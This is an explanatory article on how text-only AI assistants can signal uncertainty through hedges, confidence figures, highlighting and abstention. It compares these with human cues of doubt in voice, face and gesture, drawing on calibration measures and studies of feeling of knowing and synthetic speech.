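# How text-only assistants express uncertainty, compared with the human voice, face and hands

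## What speech conveys about certainty and what text can offer instead

People who answer a question aloud usually also indicate how sure they are. Much of that indication comes from paralinguistic cues, a term that here covers anything about how the words are delivered, including gaze, gesture and prosody (the melody, loudness, rhythm and pausing of speech). *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (2025) points out that much of the information in prosody is absent from written language.

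A text-only assistant is a language model that answers in writing, without a voice, face or body to convey certainty. Its answers are sometimes wrong, so users, like listeners, must decide how far to rely on a reply they cannot check on the spot. Developers have several written substitutes for the missing cues. The assistant can hedge, which means weakening a claim with a word or phrase such as "probably", or state a numeric confidence such as "70%". It can also abstain, declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge. The interface can highlight the less reliable parts of an answer.

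### One question, six replies

The question of when the first Eddystone lighthouse was lit has one right answer and at least three plausible wrong ones, because four towers have stood in turn on the Eddystone Rocks, about 13 miles from Plymouth. The first was lit in 1698, according to *About Smeaton's Tower*, a page by The Box, a museum in Plymouth. The later towers date from 1709, 1759 and 1882, according to *Eddystone Lighthouse*, a history by the lighthouse's operator, Trinity House.

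Someone who half remembers the date might look at the ceiling, pause, and answer with a rising pitch. The table compares that reply with five written ones.

| Form | Reply | What it carries | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken, hesitant | "Um … sixteen ninety … eight?" | A best guess, a rough degree of doubt, and the place where the doubt falls | Any figure, and the reason for the hesitation |
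| Written, plain | "It was first lit in 1698." | The answer, in the fewest words | Every sign of doubt |
| Hedged | "It was probably first lit in 1698, but I'm not certain." | The answer and a warning in everyday words | A definite strength |
| With a percentage | "It was first lit in 1698 (70% confident)." | The answer and a strength that users can compare across replies | Where the figure came from |
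| Highlighted | "It was first lit in **1698**." (the year shaded orange) | The answer and the location of the doubt | The meaning of the colour, unless there is a key |
| Abstention | "I don't know when it was first lit." | Protection against a wrong year | The best guess, even where it was right |

In the spoken reply, the second pause falls just before "eight", so a listener can guess that the century and the decade came easily and only the last digit is uncertain. In text, a hedge at the front of a sentence covers the whole sentence. That hardly matters in an answer with one fact, but in a paragraph about Winstanley, the builder of the first tower, a reader could not tell which of several dates "probably" applied to. Highlighting can show which part is uncertain, but it doesn't explain the uncertainty in ordinary words.

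Hedges and percentages can also mislead. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues reviewed the linguistic research on both in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). Speakers hedge when they are unsure, but also to be polite, when addressing people of higher status, and when a mistake would have serious consequences, so someone who says "probably" may have no doubt at all. People take multiples of five as round numbers and therefore approximate, while a figure such as 72% implies a precision that may have no basis. When nobody can compute the probability reliably, a vague word may represent the state of knowledge more fairly than an exact number.

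### Signs that leak and signs that speakers choose

The pause before "eight" and the word "probably" can both accompany doubt. The pause is a leaked sign, a by-product of the effort of answering that would occur even if the speaker didn't want to inform anyone. "Probably" is a chosen sign, which the speaker uses to convey something.

Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, describe how doubt could become audible without the speaker intending it. Mental effort tightens the vocal folds and makes them vibrate faster, so pitch rises and varies more. Articulation becomes slower and less regular. Effort also disturbs the default shape of an utterance, in which pitch and volume start high and fall as the speaker runs out of breath. The result closely resembles the doubtful voice that earlier researchers had recorded, which was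 quieter than usual and rose at the end. Goupil and colleagues think this voice is probably, at root, a natural sign of effort. Hedging in words requires much more of both people, because the speaker has to notice the doubt, be willing to share it, and choose an expression that the listener will understand in the same sense.

Researchers disagree about what "uh" and "um" are. In *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, Clark and Fox Tree (2002) describe three positions, which treat the sounds as symptoms of trouble in speaking, as non-linguistic signals like clearing one's throat, or as ordinary words. They defend the third. On their account, speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a longer one, and listeners infer from context whether the speaker is searching for a word, wants to keep the floor, or wants to give it up. One of their arguments is that English has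 two such sounds, as does every other language they examined. If the sounds were only symptoms, someone would have to identify a separate cause for each.

In two experiments reported in *Disfluency in dialogue*, Finlayson and Corley (2012) found that people were no more disfluent in dialogue than when speaking alone, although having a conversation partner changed which words they chose. A disfluency is a break in the flow of speech, such as a silent pause, a repetition or an "um". The finding counts against the simplest version of the signalling view, in which speakers use disfluencies to manage a listener's expectations and so should produce more of them when a listener is present. Subtler versions remain possible, since a habit formed in conversation could persist when people speak alone. Wehrle, Grice and Vogeley (2023), in *Filled Pauses Produced by Autistic Adults Differ in Prosodic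 Realisation*, state that speakers rarely produce filled pauses such as "um" consciously and deliberately. This doesn't rule out signalling, because people don't deliberate over most of their ordinary words either.

The rest of the voice probably mixes signals meant for listeners with signs that leak out involuntarily. Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, recorded people with no audience and still found their confidence reflected in their voices, so these cues cannot all be meant for listeners. Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026), in *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, propose that the strength of a memory affects loudness automatically, while felt confidence affects the pitch at the end of a word through a more deliberate process, though the correlations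 they report are weak. Speakers can also put on an assured voice to persuade. Even so, a leaked sign, unlike any hedge, does not depend on the speaker's willingness to admit doubt.

### Why a written answer looks fluent either way

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then selecting one. Suppose, treating a year as a single token for simplicity, that the model reaches a date and assigns 0.45 to "1698" and 0.30 to "1759". The software selects and prints "1698". The date would look the same if its probability had been 0.99, so it doesn't show the reader how uncertain the model was. If the software had selected "1759", the sentence would have been just as grammatical and smooth. Text also lacks the changes in breath and voice that can reveal a speaker's doubt, and a delay before it appears may be due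 to network traffic as easily as to a hard question.

Human writers delete their hesitations too, so a letter is also more fluent than its author. But with an assistant, nearly every sign of doubt on the screen has to be put there by training, instructions or interface design. Training can also discourage these signs. Developers commonly tune assistants with a reward model, a program that scores candidate replies by imitating human preferences. Reviewing earlier tests of such programs, Ulmer and colleagues report that plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones, and that statements with weakening phrases received negative scores. They also cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts of news articles and asked for details such as headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its replies and never declined to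 answer. The task was narrow, and newer models have since replaced those tested, but the test illustrates that when a reply had no hedge, readers had no other warning in its wording.

To display doubt, a developer needs an estimate of it, and there are three common sources. The first is the model's token probabilities. The second is agreement among repeated samples. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, put each question to a model ten times and used the share of replies giving the most frequent answer as its confidence, so seven replies of "1698" would yield 0.7. The third is to ask the model for a number, or for a reply in words whose hedges someone then interprets. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) calls these numeric and linguistic verbalization. All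 three have faults. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes how token probabilities mix doubt about the fact with the choice of wording, because "in 1698" and "the year was 1698" are different strings with one meaning. Grouping sampled answers by meaning before counting them reduces this problem, but sampling multiplies the computation needed for every reply. A percentage given on request is also generated text, and may be no more reliable than the date the model gave.

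How to produce the estimate and how to display it are separate decisions. Any of these methods could have produced the "70%" in the lighthouse reply, and the user would see no difference.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Among all the answers an assistant marks "70%", 70 in every 100 should be correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort N answers into M bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between the share of right answers (acc) and the average confidence (conf), and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

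$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Zero is perfect.

For example, an assistant might give 100 answers, 70 of them right. It marks 60 answers "90%", and 48 of those (80%) are right. It marks the other 40 "60%", and 22 of those (55%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. On average, the stated confidence differs from the actual accuracy by eight percentage points, and in this case it is too high in both groups.

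If the assistant instead writes "70%" beside all 100 answers, its calibration error drops to zero, but the percentage no longer helps a reader decide which answers to doubt. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about any constant confidence. A constant lacks discrimination, which is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant "70%" scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The assistant with two levels of confidence is less well calibrated but more informative, with a score of about 0.64.

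An assistant can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers while being badly calibrated, for example by writing "99%" beside each right answer and "95%" beside each wrong one. A user who had learned this pattern could avoid every error, but a new user would trust all 100 answers. The calibration error also depends on how many bins the researcher uses and where their edges fall. Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which of several methods scores best.

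### From the signal to the decision

Calibration and discrimination describe the assistant's output, and a researcher can compute both without involving users. Other measures describe what people do with that output. Agreement is how often a user's final answer matches the assistant's, whether or not the assistant's answer is right. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer from the assistant, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

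A user can agree with an assistant less often, and overrely on it less, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 answers are right, and each question has only one correct answer. A user who accepts everything finishes with 70 right answers, overrelying in 30 cases and underrelying in none. Suppose the assistant now adds "I'm not certain" to 20 answers picked at random, and the user rejects exactly those. On average, 14 of the 20 were right and six were wrong. Agreement falls from 100 to 80 and cases of overreliance from 30 to 24, and either change alone could be misread as a sign of a more careful user. But the user has rejected 14 right answers, and even after replacing all six wrong ones correctly would finish with 56 + 6 = 62, eight fewer than by accepting everything. The user now follows 80% of the right answers and 80%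 of the wrong ones, so the added caution has reduced reliance on both equally.

Suppose instead that hedged answers are wrong more often than the others, with 15 of the 20 wrong and five right. Agreement is again 80. The user now keeps 65 right answers and can reach at most 80 by correcting all 15 rejected errors. If a user rejects *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones, the number of right answers rises only when *r* × *b* is larger than *a*. Here the user must correct more than a third of the rejected errors to do better than by accepting every answer, and someone who knows nothing about lighthouses will struggle to do that from memory.

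Checking hedged answers against another source changes the totals, because the user keeps any answer that proves right. If the source is reliable, checking the 20 randomly hedged answers corrects six errors and brings the total to 76. Checking the 20 well-chosen ones takes the same effort but corrects 15 errors, bringing the total to 85. So even an uninformative hedge can improve results if it leads people to check a source, though a reminder to check 20 answers at random would work just as well.

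A signal of uncertainty therefore has to pass four tests, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. First, it has to track accuracy, which calibration and discrimination measure from the model's output alone. Second, readers have to notice it, and someone skimming for the year may miss the "probably" four words earlier. Third, readers have to understand it. They might take "70% confident" as a statement about how many sources agree, or orange shading as a mark of importance. Fourth, it has to lead to better decisions, with more right answers or the same number for less checking. A signal can pass one test and fail the next. For example, the user noticed the randomly placed hedge and understood it as a warning, but did worse because they acted on it. A signal can also fail the third test and still pass the fourth. A reader who thinks the orange shading marks 1698 as the important part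 of the sentence may look the year up for that reason and get it right.

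## Recordings of speakers and tests of listeners

Psychologists have studied spoken signs of doubt in two steps. First, they record people answering factual questions and have each speaker rate how well they know each answer. This rating is called the feeling of knowing (FOK). Then they play the recordings to other people, who rate how well the speaker seems to know the answer. This rating is called the feeling of another's knowing (FOAK). The first step tests whether replies with a low FOK sound or look different from the rest, and the second tests whether other people can detect the difference.

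Later studies followed the method Smith and Clark used in *On the course of answering questions* (1993). They asked each participant 40 questions in a conversational setting. Participants then rated, for each question, how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer, a rating called the "feeling of knowing". A multiple-choice test then checked whether they could. Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues summarise the results in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (2003). The lower the feeling of knowing, the longer speakers took to answer, and the more often they ended on a rising pitch, said "uh" or "um", or added a face-saving comment. Smith and Clark thought speakers showed doubt to avoid implying that they were certain, and to make a possible mistake less embarrassing.

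A feeling of knowing (FOK) differs slightly from confidence in the answer just given. Someone who says that the first Eddystone lighthouse dates from 1759 may be unsure of that year and still expect to recognise the correct one, 1698, in a list.

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, recorded their own speakers and found the same pattern as Smith and Clark. They then added a test of listeners, playing them a selection of the replies. The listeners gave lower FOAK ratings to answers that came slowly or ended on a rising pitch, so they were responding to some of the same features that accompanied speakers' low FOK.

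### A slow answer and a slow "I don't know"

The pattern reversed when speakers said that they didn't know. In Smith and Clark's recordings, speakers who hesitated before saying "I don't know" were more likely to feel that they would recognise the answer than those who said it quickly. Brennan and Williams's listeners judged speakers' knowledge accordingly, giving lower ratings when a long delay came before an answer and higher ratings when it came before "I don't know".

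Both results make sense if a pause is a sign of searching. Someone who has never heard of the Eddystone Rocks has nothing to search for and can say so at once. Someone who once read a book about lighthouses may spend several seconds trying to remember the date before giving up, and would have a better chance of picking it from a list. If that person does give a date, the pause suggests that it was hard to remember and may be wrong. Listeners therefore have to interpret a pause together with the words that follow. A written "I don't know" looks the same from either person.

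### Adding the face

Swerts and colleagues repeated the design with a camera. They asked 20 colleagues and students at Tilburg University 40 questions each, taken from an intelligence test and Trivial Pursuit, and promised a small reward for the highest score to encourage guessing. The speakers believed the study was about the difficulty of the questions. According to *Speech disfluencies and hand gestures as metacognitive cues*, they could not see the experimenter in case a visible listener influenced their replies.

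The 800 replies consisted of 704 answers, of which 575 were right, and 96 non-answers such as "no idea". Four coders, who did not have the FOK scores, noted which of nine cues each reply contained. The three audible cues were a delay, a filled pause, and a high pitch at the end. The six visible cues were eyebrow movement, a smile, looking down, looking up, looking to the side, and a "funny face", meaning any marked departure from a neutral expression. The table gives the average FOK, on a scale from 1 to 7, for replies with and without each cue.

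| Cue | Answers without it | Answers with it | Non-answers without it | Non-answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 6.54 | 5.24 | 2.40 | 3.81 |
| Filled pause | 6.50 | 5.79 | 2.64 | 5.00 |
| High final pitch | 6.43 | 6.08 | 2.85 | 4.00 |
| Eyebrow movement | 6.46 | 5.74 | 2.85 | 3.61 |
| Smile | 6.35 | 6.07 | 2.86 | 3.52 |
| Looking down | 6.45 | 6.07 | 2.51 | 3.68 |
| Looking up | 6.47 | 5.94 | 2.41 | 3.92 |
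| Looking to the side | 6.64 | 5.98 | 2.71 | 3.11 |
| Funny face | 6.37 | 5.17 | 3.02 | 3.17 |

The original paper has the column headings "present" and "absent" the other way round, which contradicts the text and is almost certainly a mistake. The average FOK for all answers was 6.32. If answers with a funny face had averaged 6.37 and those without one 5.17, about 96% of the answers would have needed a funny face to give that average. With the headings swapped, the share is a believable 4%. *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech* (Krahmer and Swerts, 2005) also reports that adults were more likely to produce fillers, delays, eyebrow movements and funny faces when uncertain.

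Every cue went with a lower FOK in answers and a higher one in non-answers, although for non-answers the differences in eyebrow movement, smiles, sideways looks and funny faces could be due to chance. The reversal that Smith and Clark found in timing therefore extends to where people look. Cues were also more informative together. The number of cues in a reply had a correlation of −0.42 with FOK for answers and +0.46 for non-answers. These correlations are substantial for unprompted behaviour, but the number of cues accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in FOK.

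For the listening test, Swerts and colleagues chose 30 answers and 30 non-answers from the replies and played the clips to 120 students without the questions. A third of the students saw and heard the clips, a third only saw them, and a third only heard them. For answers, the students rated how certain the speaker appeared, and for non-answers, how likely the speaker was to recognise the right answer, again from 1 to 7.

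| What the students had | Rating of high-FOK replies | Rating of low-FOK replies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 4.43 | 2.90 | 1.53 |
| Sound only | 4.89 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| Picture and sound | 5.05 | 2.37 | 2.69 |

The students could tell high from low in all three conditions. They did better with sound than with pictures, and best with both. Answers were easier to judge than non-answers, with a gap of 2.62 for answers and 1.68 for non-answers. Krahmer and Swerts report that a later journal paper, *Audiovisual prosody and feeling of knowing* (2005), reached the same conclusion about combining sound and pictures.

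The gaps probably exaggerate what people can do in ordinary conversation, because the researchers used only each speaker's two highest and two lowest FOK scores and left out the middle, where most real uncertainty lies. The comparison also doesn't fully separate face from voice. Swerts and colleagues point out that viewers can see in a silent clip that someone has not started to speak, so part of their success may come from the delay and not from the expression. The sound clips included the words, which can also show what a speaker knows. One speaker, asked who drew the pictures in a children's book, mistakenly gave the illustrator's name as the writer's and then admitted to not knowing who made the drawings. A listener could guess from the words alone that this person knew something about the book and might recognise the right name in a list.

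Krahmer and Swerts then compared adults with children aged seven and eight. The children's cues also varied with their uncertainty, but the differences were smaller and less often significant. Adults and children both judged adult speakers more accurately than child speakers, and children judged less accurately overall. These results suggest that people partly learn to display doubt, since cues that were purely by-products of mental effort should be as clear in children as in adults. The evidence is not decisive, because the children rated their own knowledge on a simpler five-point scale of sad to smiling faces, and less precise ratings would also weaken the correlations.

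### Finding out which sounds matter

A doubtful reply may be slower, quieter and higher at the end all at once, so unaltered recordings can't show which of these features listeners respond to. Goupil and colleagues separated the features by altering recordings at random in a study with 20 French speakers. It is the first of four studies in their paper, which had 115 listeners in all.

One man and one woman recorded two-syllable nonsense words, such as "bazin" and "vizou". Software flattened the pitch of each recording and then changed its pitch, loudness and speed at several points, typically by about a semitone in pitch and less than two decibels in loudness. Listeners heard 880 pairs, each with two versions of the same word by the same speaker, and chose the version that sounded more certain. In another session a week apart, they heard the pairs again and chose the version in which the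 speaker seemed to be lying. A single choice reveals little, so the analysis used a technique called reverse correlation. It subtracts the average pitch, loudness and speed patterns of the rejected versions from those of the chosen ones to show what the listener was listening for.

A voice sounded doubtful when it rose in pitch towards the end, was quieter at the beginning, was slower, or varied more in pitch and speed. The same features made it sound dishonest. Listeners chose the same member of a pair as both more certain and more honest 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. The achievable maximum was well below 100%, because listeners who unknowingly heard the same pair twice in the certainty session repeated their choice only 70% of the time.

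The average pitch of a speaker's voice did not reliably affect how certain listeners rated the speaker. Yet when Goupil and colleagues later asked 40 other listeners to describe how a person who is certain sounds, a low voice was one of the few features they tended to agree on. These listeners' stated beliefs also did not predict how they rated certainty. People can evidently use these cues without knowing which ones they are using, so asking them is a poor way to identify the cues.

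In the remaining studies, the researchers applied the average "certain" and "doubtful" shapes to the nonsense words and played them to new listeners. Twenty-two English and 21 Spanish speakers with no exposure to French rated them much as 20 French speakers did. Goupil and colleagues take this as evidence that the signature comes from the physical effects of effort, not from a convention of one language. But all three languages are European, and the researchers would like to see tests with speakers of tonal languages and of languages in which ordinary statements often rise in pitch.

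The last study was about attention. Forty French listeners, who had been told nothing about tone of voice, listened to six nonsense words and then picked which of three written words they had heard. They were slightly better at recognising words spoken in a doubtful or dishonest tone, even though tone had nothing to do with the task. Their discrimination score, d′, which is zero at chance, was 1.80 for these words and 1.68 for the others. Goupil and colleagues note that if the effect lasts, people may remember unreliable information better than reliable information.

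### Whether the hands help

Many people believe that gestures reveal how well a speaker knows the subject. *Non-verbal cues in eyewitness testimonies do not predict accuracy or credibility assessments* (Raver, Lindholm and Alm, 2025) reviews research in which judges, for example, report relying on gestures, gaze and posture to assess witnesses. Such reports need testing because people describe their own use of vocal cues so poorly.

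*Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures* (Ozer, Eskenazi and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how people judge what a speaker knows. In the first, participants watched videos of people giving directions, either fluently or disfluently and either with or without gestures, while faces, clothes and backgrounds varied naturally. In the second, an actress kept wording and intonation constant against the same background, and the researchers distinguished iconic gestures, which depict something, from beat gestures, which mark rhythm. In both studies, participants gave disfluent speakers lower "feeling of another's knowing" (FOAK) ratings, and neither the presence nor the type of gesture had a significant effect.

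Can Avcı, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* that participants noticed the gestures but did not take them as signs of knowledge or ignorance. This was true even of those who scored high on a gesture-awareness questionnaire. An earlier conference abstract by Avcı, Eskenazi and Göksun, *Investigating the Influence of Disfluencies and Gestures in Assessing Others' Knowledge*, describes the same four combinations of fluency and gesture with 42 participants. At least some of this work therefore used small samples, in which a small effect of gesture could have gone undetected.

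Listeners may also have little reason to treat gestures as separate evidence. *When Speech Stops, Gesture Stops*, a study of Dutch and Italian speakers, found that people make the great majority of their gestures while speaking fluently and tend to keep their hands still when they get stuck. In ordinary conversation, then, moving hands mostly repeat what fluent speech has already conveyed. This result should not be generalized to all hand movements, because a shrug or a flip of the palms, unlike an iconic or beat gesture, can mean "I don't know" by itself. Goupil and colleagues list both shrugs and palm flips among the known signs of uncertainty.

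### Sounding sure and being right

The studies of FOK and FOAK compare a listener's impression with a speaker's feeling, but someone using the answer wants to know whether it is right. Speakers can feel sure of a wrong answer, and they then give few signs of doubt for a listener to detect. In the Tilburg recordings, speakers who gave a wrong answer still had an average FOK of 5.29 out of 7, compared with 6.55 for those who were right.

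Goupil and Aucouturier looked for signs of error that do not depend on the speaker's confidence. They tested 40 people individually. A nonsense word flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds, followed by a visual mask after a varying delay, which made some words much harder to read than others. The participant then saw two similar words, said aloud which one had appeared, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The 9,033 usable recordings let the researchers compare right and wrong replies given with equal confidence.

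Pitch at the end of the word depended only on the speaker's confidence. Earlier in the word, pitch also depended on accuracy, and was higher in right replies than in wrong ones even when speakers felt equally sure of both. Overall loudness was more closely related to accuracy than to confidence. The voice therefore contained some information about errors that the speakers had missed.

To measure how much the recordings revealed about accuracy, Goupil and Aucouturier used a program that compared each recording with the most similar ones in a training set and predicted whether the reply was right. Half of the replies were right, so guessing would score about 50%. The program scored 60.2% when speakers were fully confident and 54.6% at the next level down. At the two lowest levels it did not do clearly better than chance, and its overall score was 54.5%. The result for fully confident replies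 is the most useful, because listeners are least likely to suspect a confident error. But 60% is still weak evidence about any single answer, and Goupil and Aucouturier leave open whether human listeners can use the same information. They also found that intonation reflected confidence and accuracy more strongly in participants who were better at the task, so the voice may be least informative in the people who make the most mistakes.

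Other studies agree that the voice carries such information, but disagree about which features carry it. *The Sound of Recall*, an analysis of more than 10,000 spoken responses in a memory task, links accuracy mainly to loudness and confidence mainly to pitch and speed. *The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions* (2025) instead found that speed of speech and the time taken to start speaking predicted accuracy beyond the speakers' own confidence ratings, and that pitch and loudness added nothing further. The meaning of speed seems to depend on the task. Goupil and Aucouturier's confident speakers drew their words out, but listeners in the reverse-correlation study heard slow speech as doubtful, so a listener who relied on speed would have misjudged those speakers. Goupil and Aucouturier suspect that the time pressure in their task explains the slow speech.

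Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues (2025), in *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, moved the two-step design from nonsense words and trivia to eyewitness testimony, where people have to rely on what someone tells them. They extracted 3,344 checkable statements from interviews with 51 people who had watched a film of a staged crime. Correct statements were louder and faster than incorrect ones and had shorter pauses. The researchers then played 500 of the statements, half of them correct, to 277 people in Sweden, the United States and India. Each person heard 100 and judged whether each was correct. The witnesses spoke Swedish, which none of the American or Indian listeners understood.

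All three groups did only slightly better than chance, with no significant difference between them. Gustafsson and colleagues put performance at around 55%. Listeners accepted 65% of the right statements and 59% of the wrong ones. The average d′ was 0.19, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55 if listeners' impressions follow normal distributions of equal spread. The assistant in the earlier example that marked its answers "90%" or "60%" scored 0.64. Its figures were invented and the task was different, but the comparison shows that a written signal wouldn't have to be very good to match unaided listeners.

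The study also complicates the claim that doubt sounds the same in every language. Listeners' ratings of how confident a witness sounded correlated with the witness's own confidence at 0.19 among Swedish listeners, 0.04 among Americans, and close to zero among Indians. Goupil and colleagues' listeners did far better across languages, but they heard a deliberately constructed pattern rather than natural speech. The Swedes' advantage may come from understanding the words, including hedges such as "I think he was around 30", rather than from prosody.

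Visible behaviour was even less useful for judging accuracy. Raver and colleagues coded 12 cues, including fidgeting, smiles, shifts of gaze and eyebrow movement, in 680 statements by 36 witnesses. After correction for the number of tests, no cue distinguished right statements from wrong ones or was related to how credible observers found the witness. The evidence on credibility is weaker, because observers rated each witness once, based on the opening account, while the coders scored every statement.

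One cue, an animated or grimacing face, was more common when witnesses were less confident. Raver and colleagues call the effect minimal because each unit of confidence lowered the odds of such an expression by only 3%. But if that unit was one point on their 100-point scale, a 20-point rise in confidence would cut the odds by nearly half. That would be consistent with the funny faces in Tilburg. It would also mean that the face shows something about how sure people feel, even where it doesn't show whether they are right.

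### When the speaker may be bluffing

Gustafsson and colleagues told their listeners that the witnesses were sincere. Goupil and colleagues tested how listeners judge voices when they have reason to think speakers are insincere. Two groups of 20 heard the same altered nonsense words, some with the certain or honest shape and some with the doubtful or dishonest one. The first group believed that the speakers were answering questions of varying difficulty, and rated how certain they were. Seventeen of the 20 rated voices with the certain or honest shape as more certain, and three made no clear distinction.

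The second group believed that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing, and rated whether they were lying. These listeners could still hear the difference between the voices, but they no longer agreed on what it meant. Only eight took the doubtful voices for liars. Seven suspected the assured voices instead, apparently because they expected a bluffer to put on confidence, and five made no clear distinction.

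Their suspicion was reasonable, because speakers can put on an assured voice. For the same reason, Goupil and colleagues conclude that no feature of the voice is a guaranteed sign of lying. An assured tone is therefore most informative when the speaker has no motive to fake it. Someone other than the speaker can also add one easily. In the experiments, software added certainty and doubt to recordings of speakers who had felt neither, and only three of the 115 listeners remarked afterwards that the voices sounded artificial. A developer could add certainty or doubt to a synthetic voice in the same way.

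## Experiments that remove the voice or give a machine one

Recordings show which sounds go with doubt, but measuring what a reader loses without those sounds requires changing the medium. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments that did this for tone. In one, students sent each other short statements on everyday topics, some sincere and some sarcastic, by e-mail or as voice recordings. The senders expected their partners to recognise the tone about 78% of the time in both media. Their partners were right 73% of the time with recordings and 56% with e-mails. Guessing would have given them about 50%.

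The voice therefore raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points, though the senders hadn't expected it to make any difference. Kruger and colleagues attributed the senders' mistake to egocentrism. Someone who means a sentence sarcastically "hears" it that way while typing and has trouble imagining a reader who doesn't.

The experiments tested sarcasm, humour and emotion, not certainty. Removing the voice may lose less information about certainty, because English has many words that mark doubt but no standard word that marks sarcasm. A writer who uses "probably" can restore some of what the voice would have conveyed. To measure how much is lost for certainty, a researcher could play hesitant and fluent answers to one group, show another group only the words, and compare how well each group judged the speakers' feeling of knowing (FOK).

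### Typed hesitation

People who write informally often imitate the way a voice expresses uncertainty. They type "hmm", stretch "um" to "ummm", leave dots after a date ("1698…") or put a question mark after a statement ("1698?"). Writers choose these signs and can delete them before sending, even though they look like transcribed speech.

Typed signs of doubt are also ambiguous. Dots can stand for a pause, suggest irritation or leave the reader to fill in the rest. "Hmm" often introduces a disagreement. The question mark is the closest equivalent of a final rise in pitch, but it can also mark a request for confirmation. The e-mail experiments don't show whether readers would take any of these marks as doubt about a fact. They do suggest that a writer's own impression is a poor guide to how readers will take them, and this also applies to a designer who drafts an assistant's replies and can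 "hear" the hesitation in "Hmm… 1698?"

A proper test would add one mark of uncertainty at a time to the same answer and ask readers how certain it seemed. Phoneticians have already run the equivalent test with synthetic speech.

### A robot that says "uh"

*Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 56 German speakers, half of them autistic, heard short exchanges between a person and a fictional image-recognition robot. The person asked "What do you see?" and the robot gave a one-word answer, such as "Bananas". The robot's voice came from an articulatory synthesiser, a program that models the vocal tract and vocal folds, so the researchers could change one feature of an answer without changing the others. They added an "uh", lengthened the silence before the answer from one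 second to four, or replaced the normal fall in pitch with a moderate or strong rise. Listeners rated each answer from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain).

| Cues added to the answer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 4.18 |
| Moderate rise in pitch | 3.34 |
| Long pause | 3.21 |
| Strong rise in pitch | 2.73 |
| "Uh" | 2.48 |
| "Uh" and long pause | 2.14 |
| Long pause and strong rise | 2.02 |
| "Uh" and strong rise | 1.91 |
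| All three | 1.59 |

Every cue made the robot sound less certain. An "uh" lasting about a third of a second had more effect than three extra seconds of silence. Bellinghausen and colleagues point out that listeners could take the silence for the time the robot needed to process the picture, which may explain the difference.

Combining cues made answers sound more doubtful than single cues did, but by less than the sum of their separate effects. On its own, "uh" lowered the rating by 1.70 points and a strong rise lowered it by 1.45. Together they lowered it by 2.27, although the bottom of the scale may have limited the drop. Naturalness ratings did not differ reliably between conditions, so the cues weren't simply making the synthesiser sound worse.

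The researchers told the listeners that the robot could express uncertainty, then asked them to rate it. The results therefore show that people can interpret these cues when they are looking for them. Someone who only wants to know what is in the picture might miss them.

Autistic listeners also heard the differences. Across all the combinations of cues, they rated the hesitant answers as more certain on average than the other group did, at 2.46 against 2.13. The researchers call this pooled difference significant in their abstract, but it is not significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that they apply in their results. Each person also heard each combination only once, so the study could easily have missed a real difference or exaggerated a small one. Even a modest difference would matter for an assistant that had to work for everyone, because some users would hear less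 doubt than the designer intended.

Bellinghausen and colleagues report that Székely and colleagues found a neural speech synthesiser sounded less certain when it spoke with less vocal effort, used filled pauses, or drew out small grammatical words. In a study by Betz and colleagues, listeners took a stretched beginning of a word as doubt about that word, and a stretched ending as doubt about the next one. A synthetic voice could in principle stretch sounds this way to show doubt about only the last digit of 1698, as a human speaker can with a well-placed pause.

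### Hesitation and competence

A speaker can sound doubtful without seeming less capable. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had people in Ireland play an online game with a simulated speech agent. The player and the agent took turns describing objects on a grid and picking out the object the other had described. Some players heard a fluent agent, and others heard one that began its descriptions with "uh" or "um". Players rated the agent's competence and dependability, among other qualities, before and after the game.

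The fluent and disfluent agents started with similar competence ratings. After the game, the fluent agent's ratings had fallen, while the disfluent agent's had hardly changed. Jacka and colleagues had expected hesitation to make an agent seem less competent. They suggest that hesitation may have suited a game in which neither player could see everything, so the fluent agent sounded out of place. The paper reports 61 participants, but the two groups, of 30 and 26 people, add up to 56, which is also the number in the analysis of the ratings. The result needs repeating because the groups were small.

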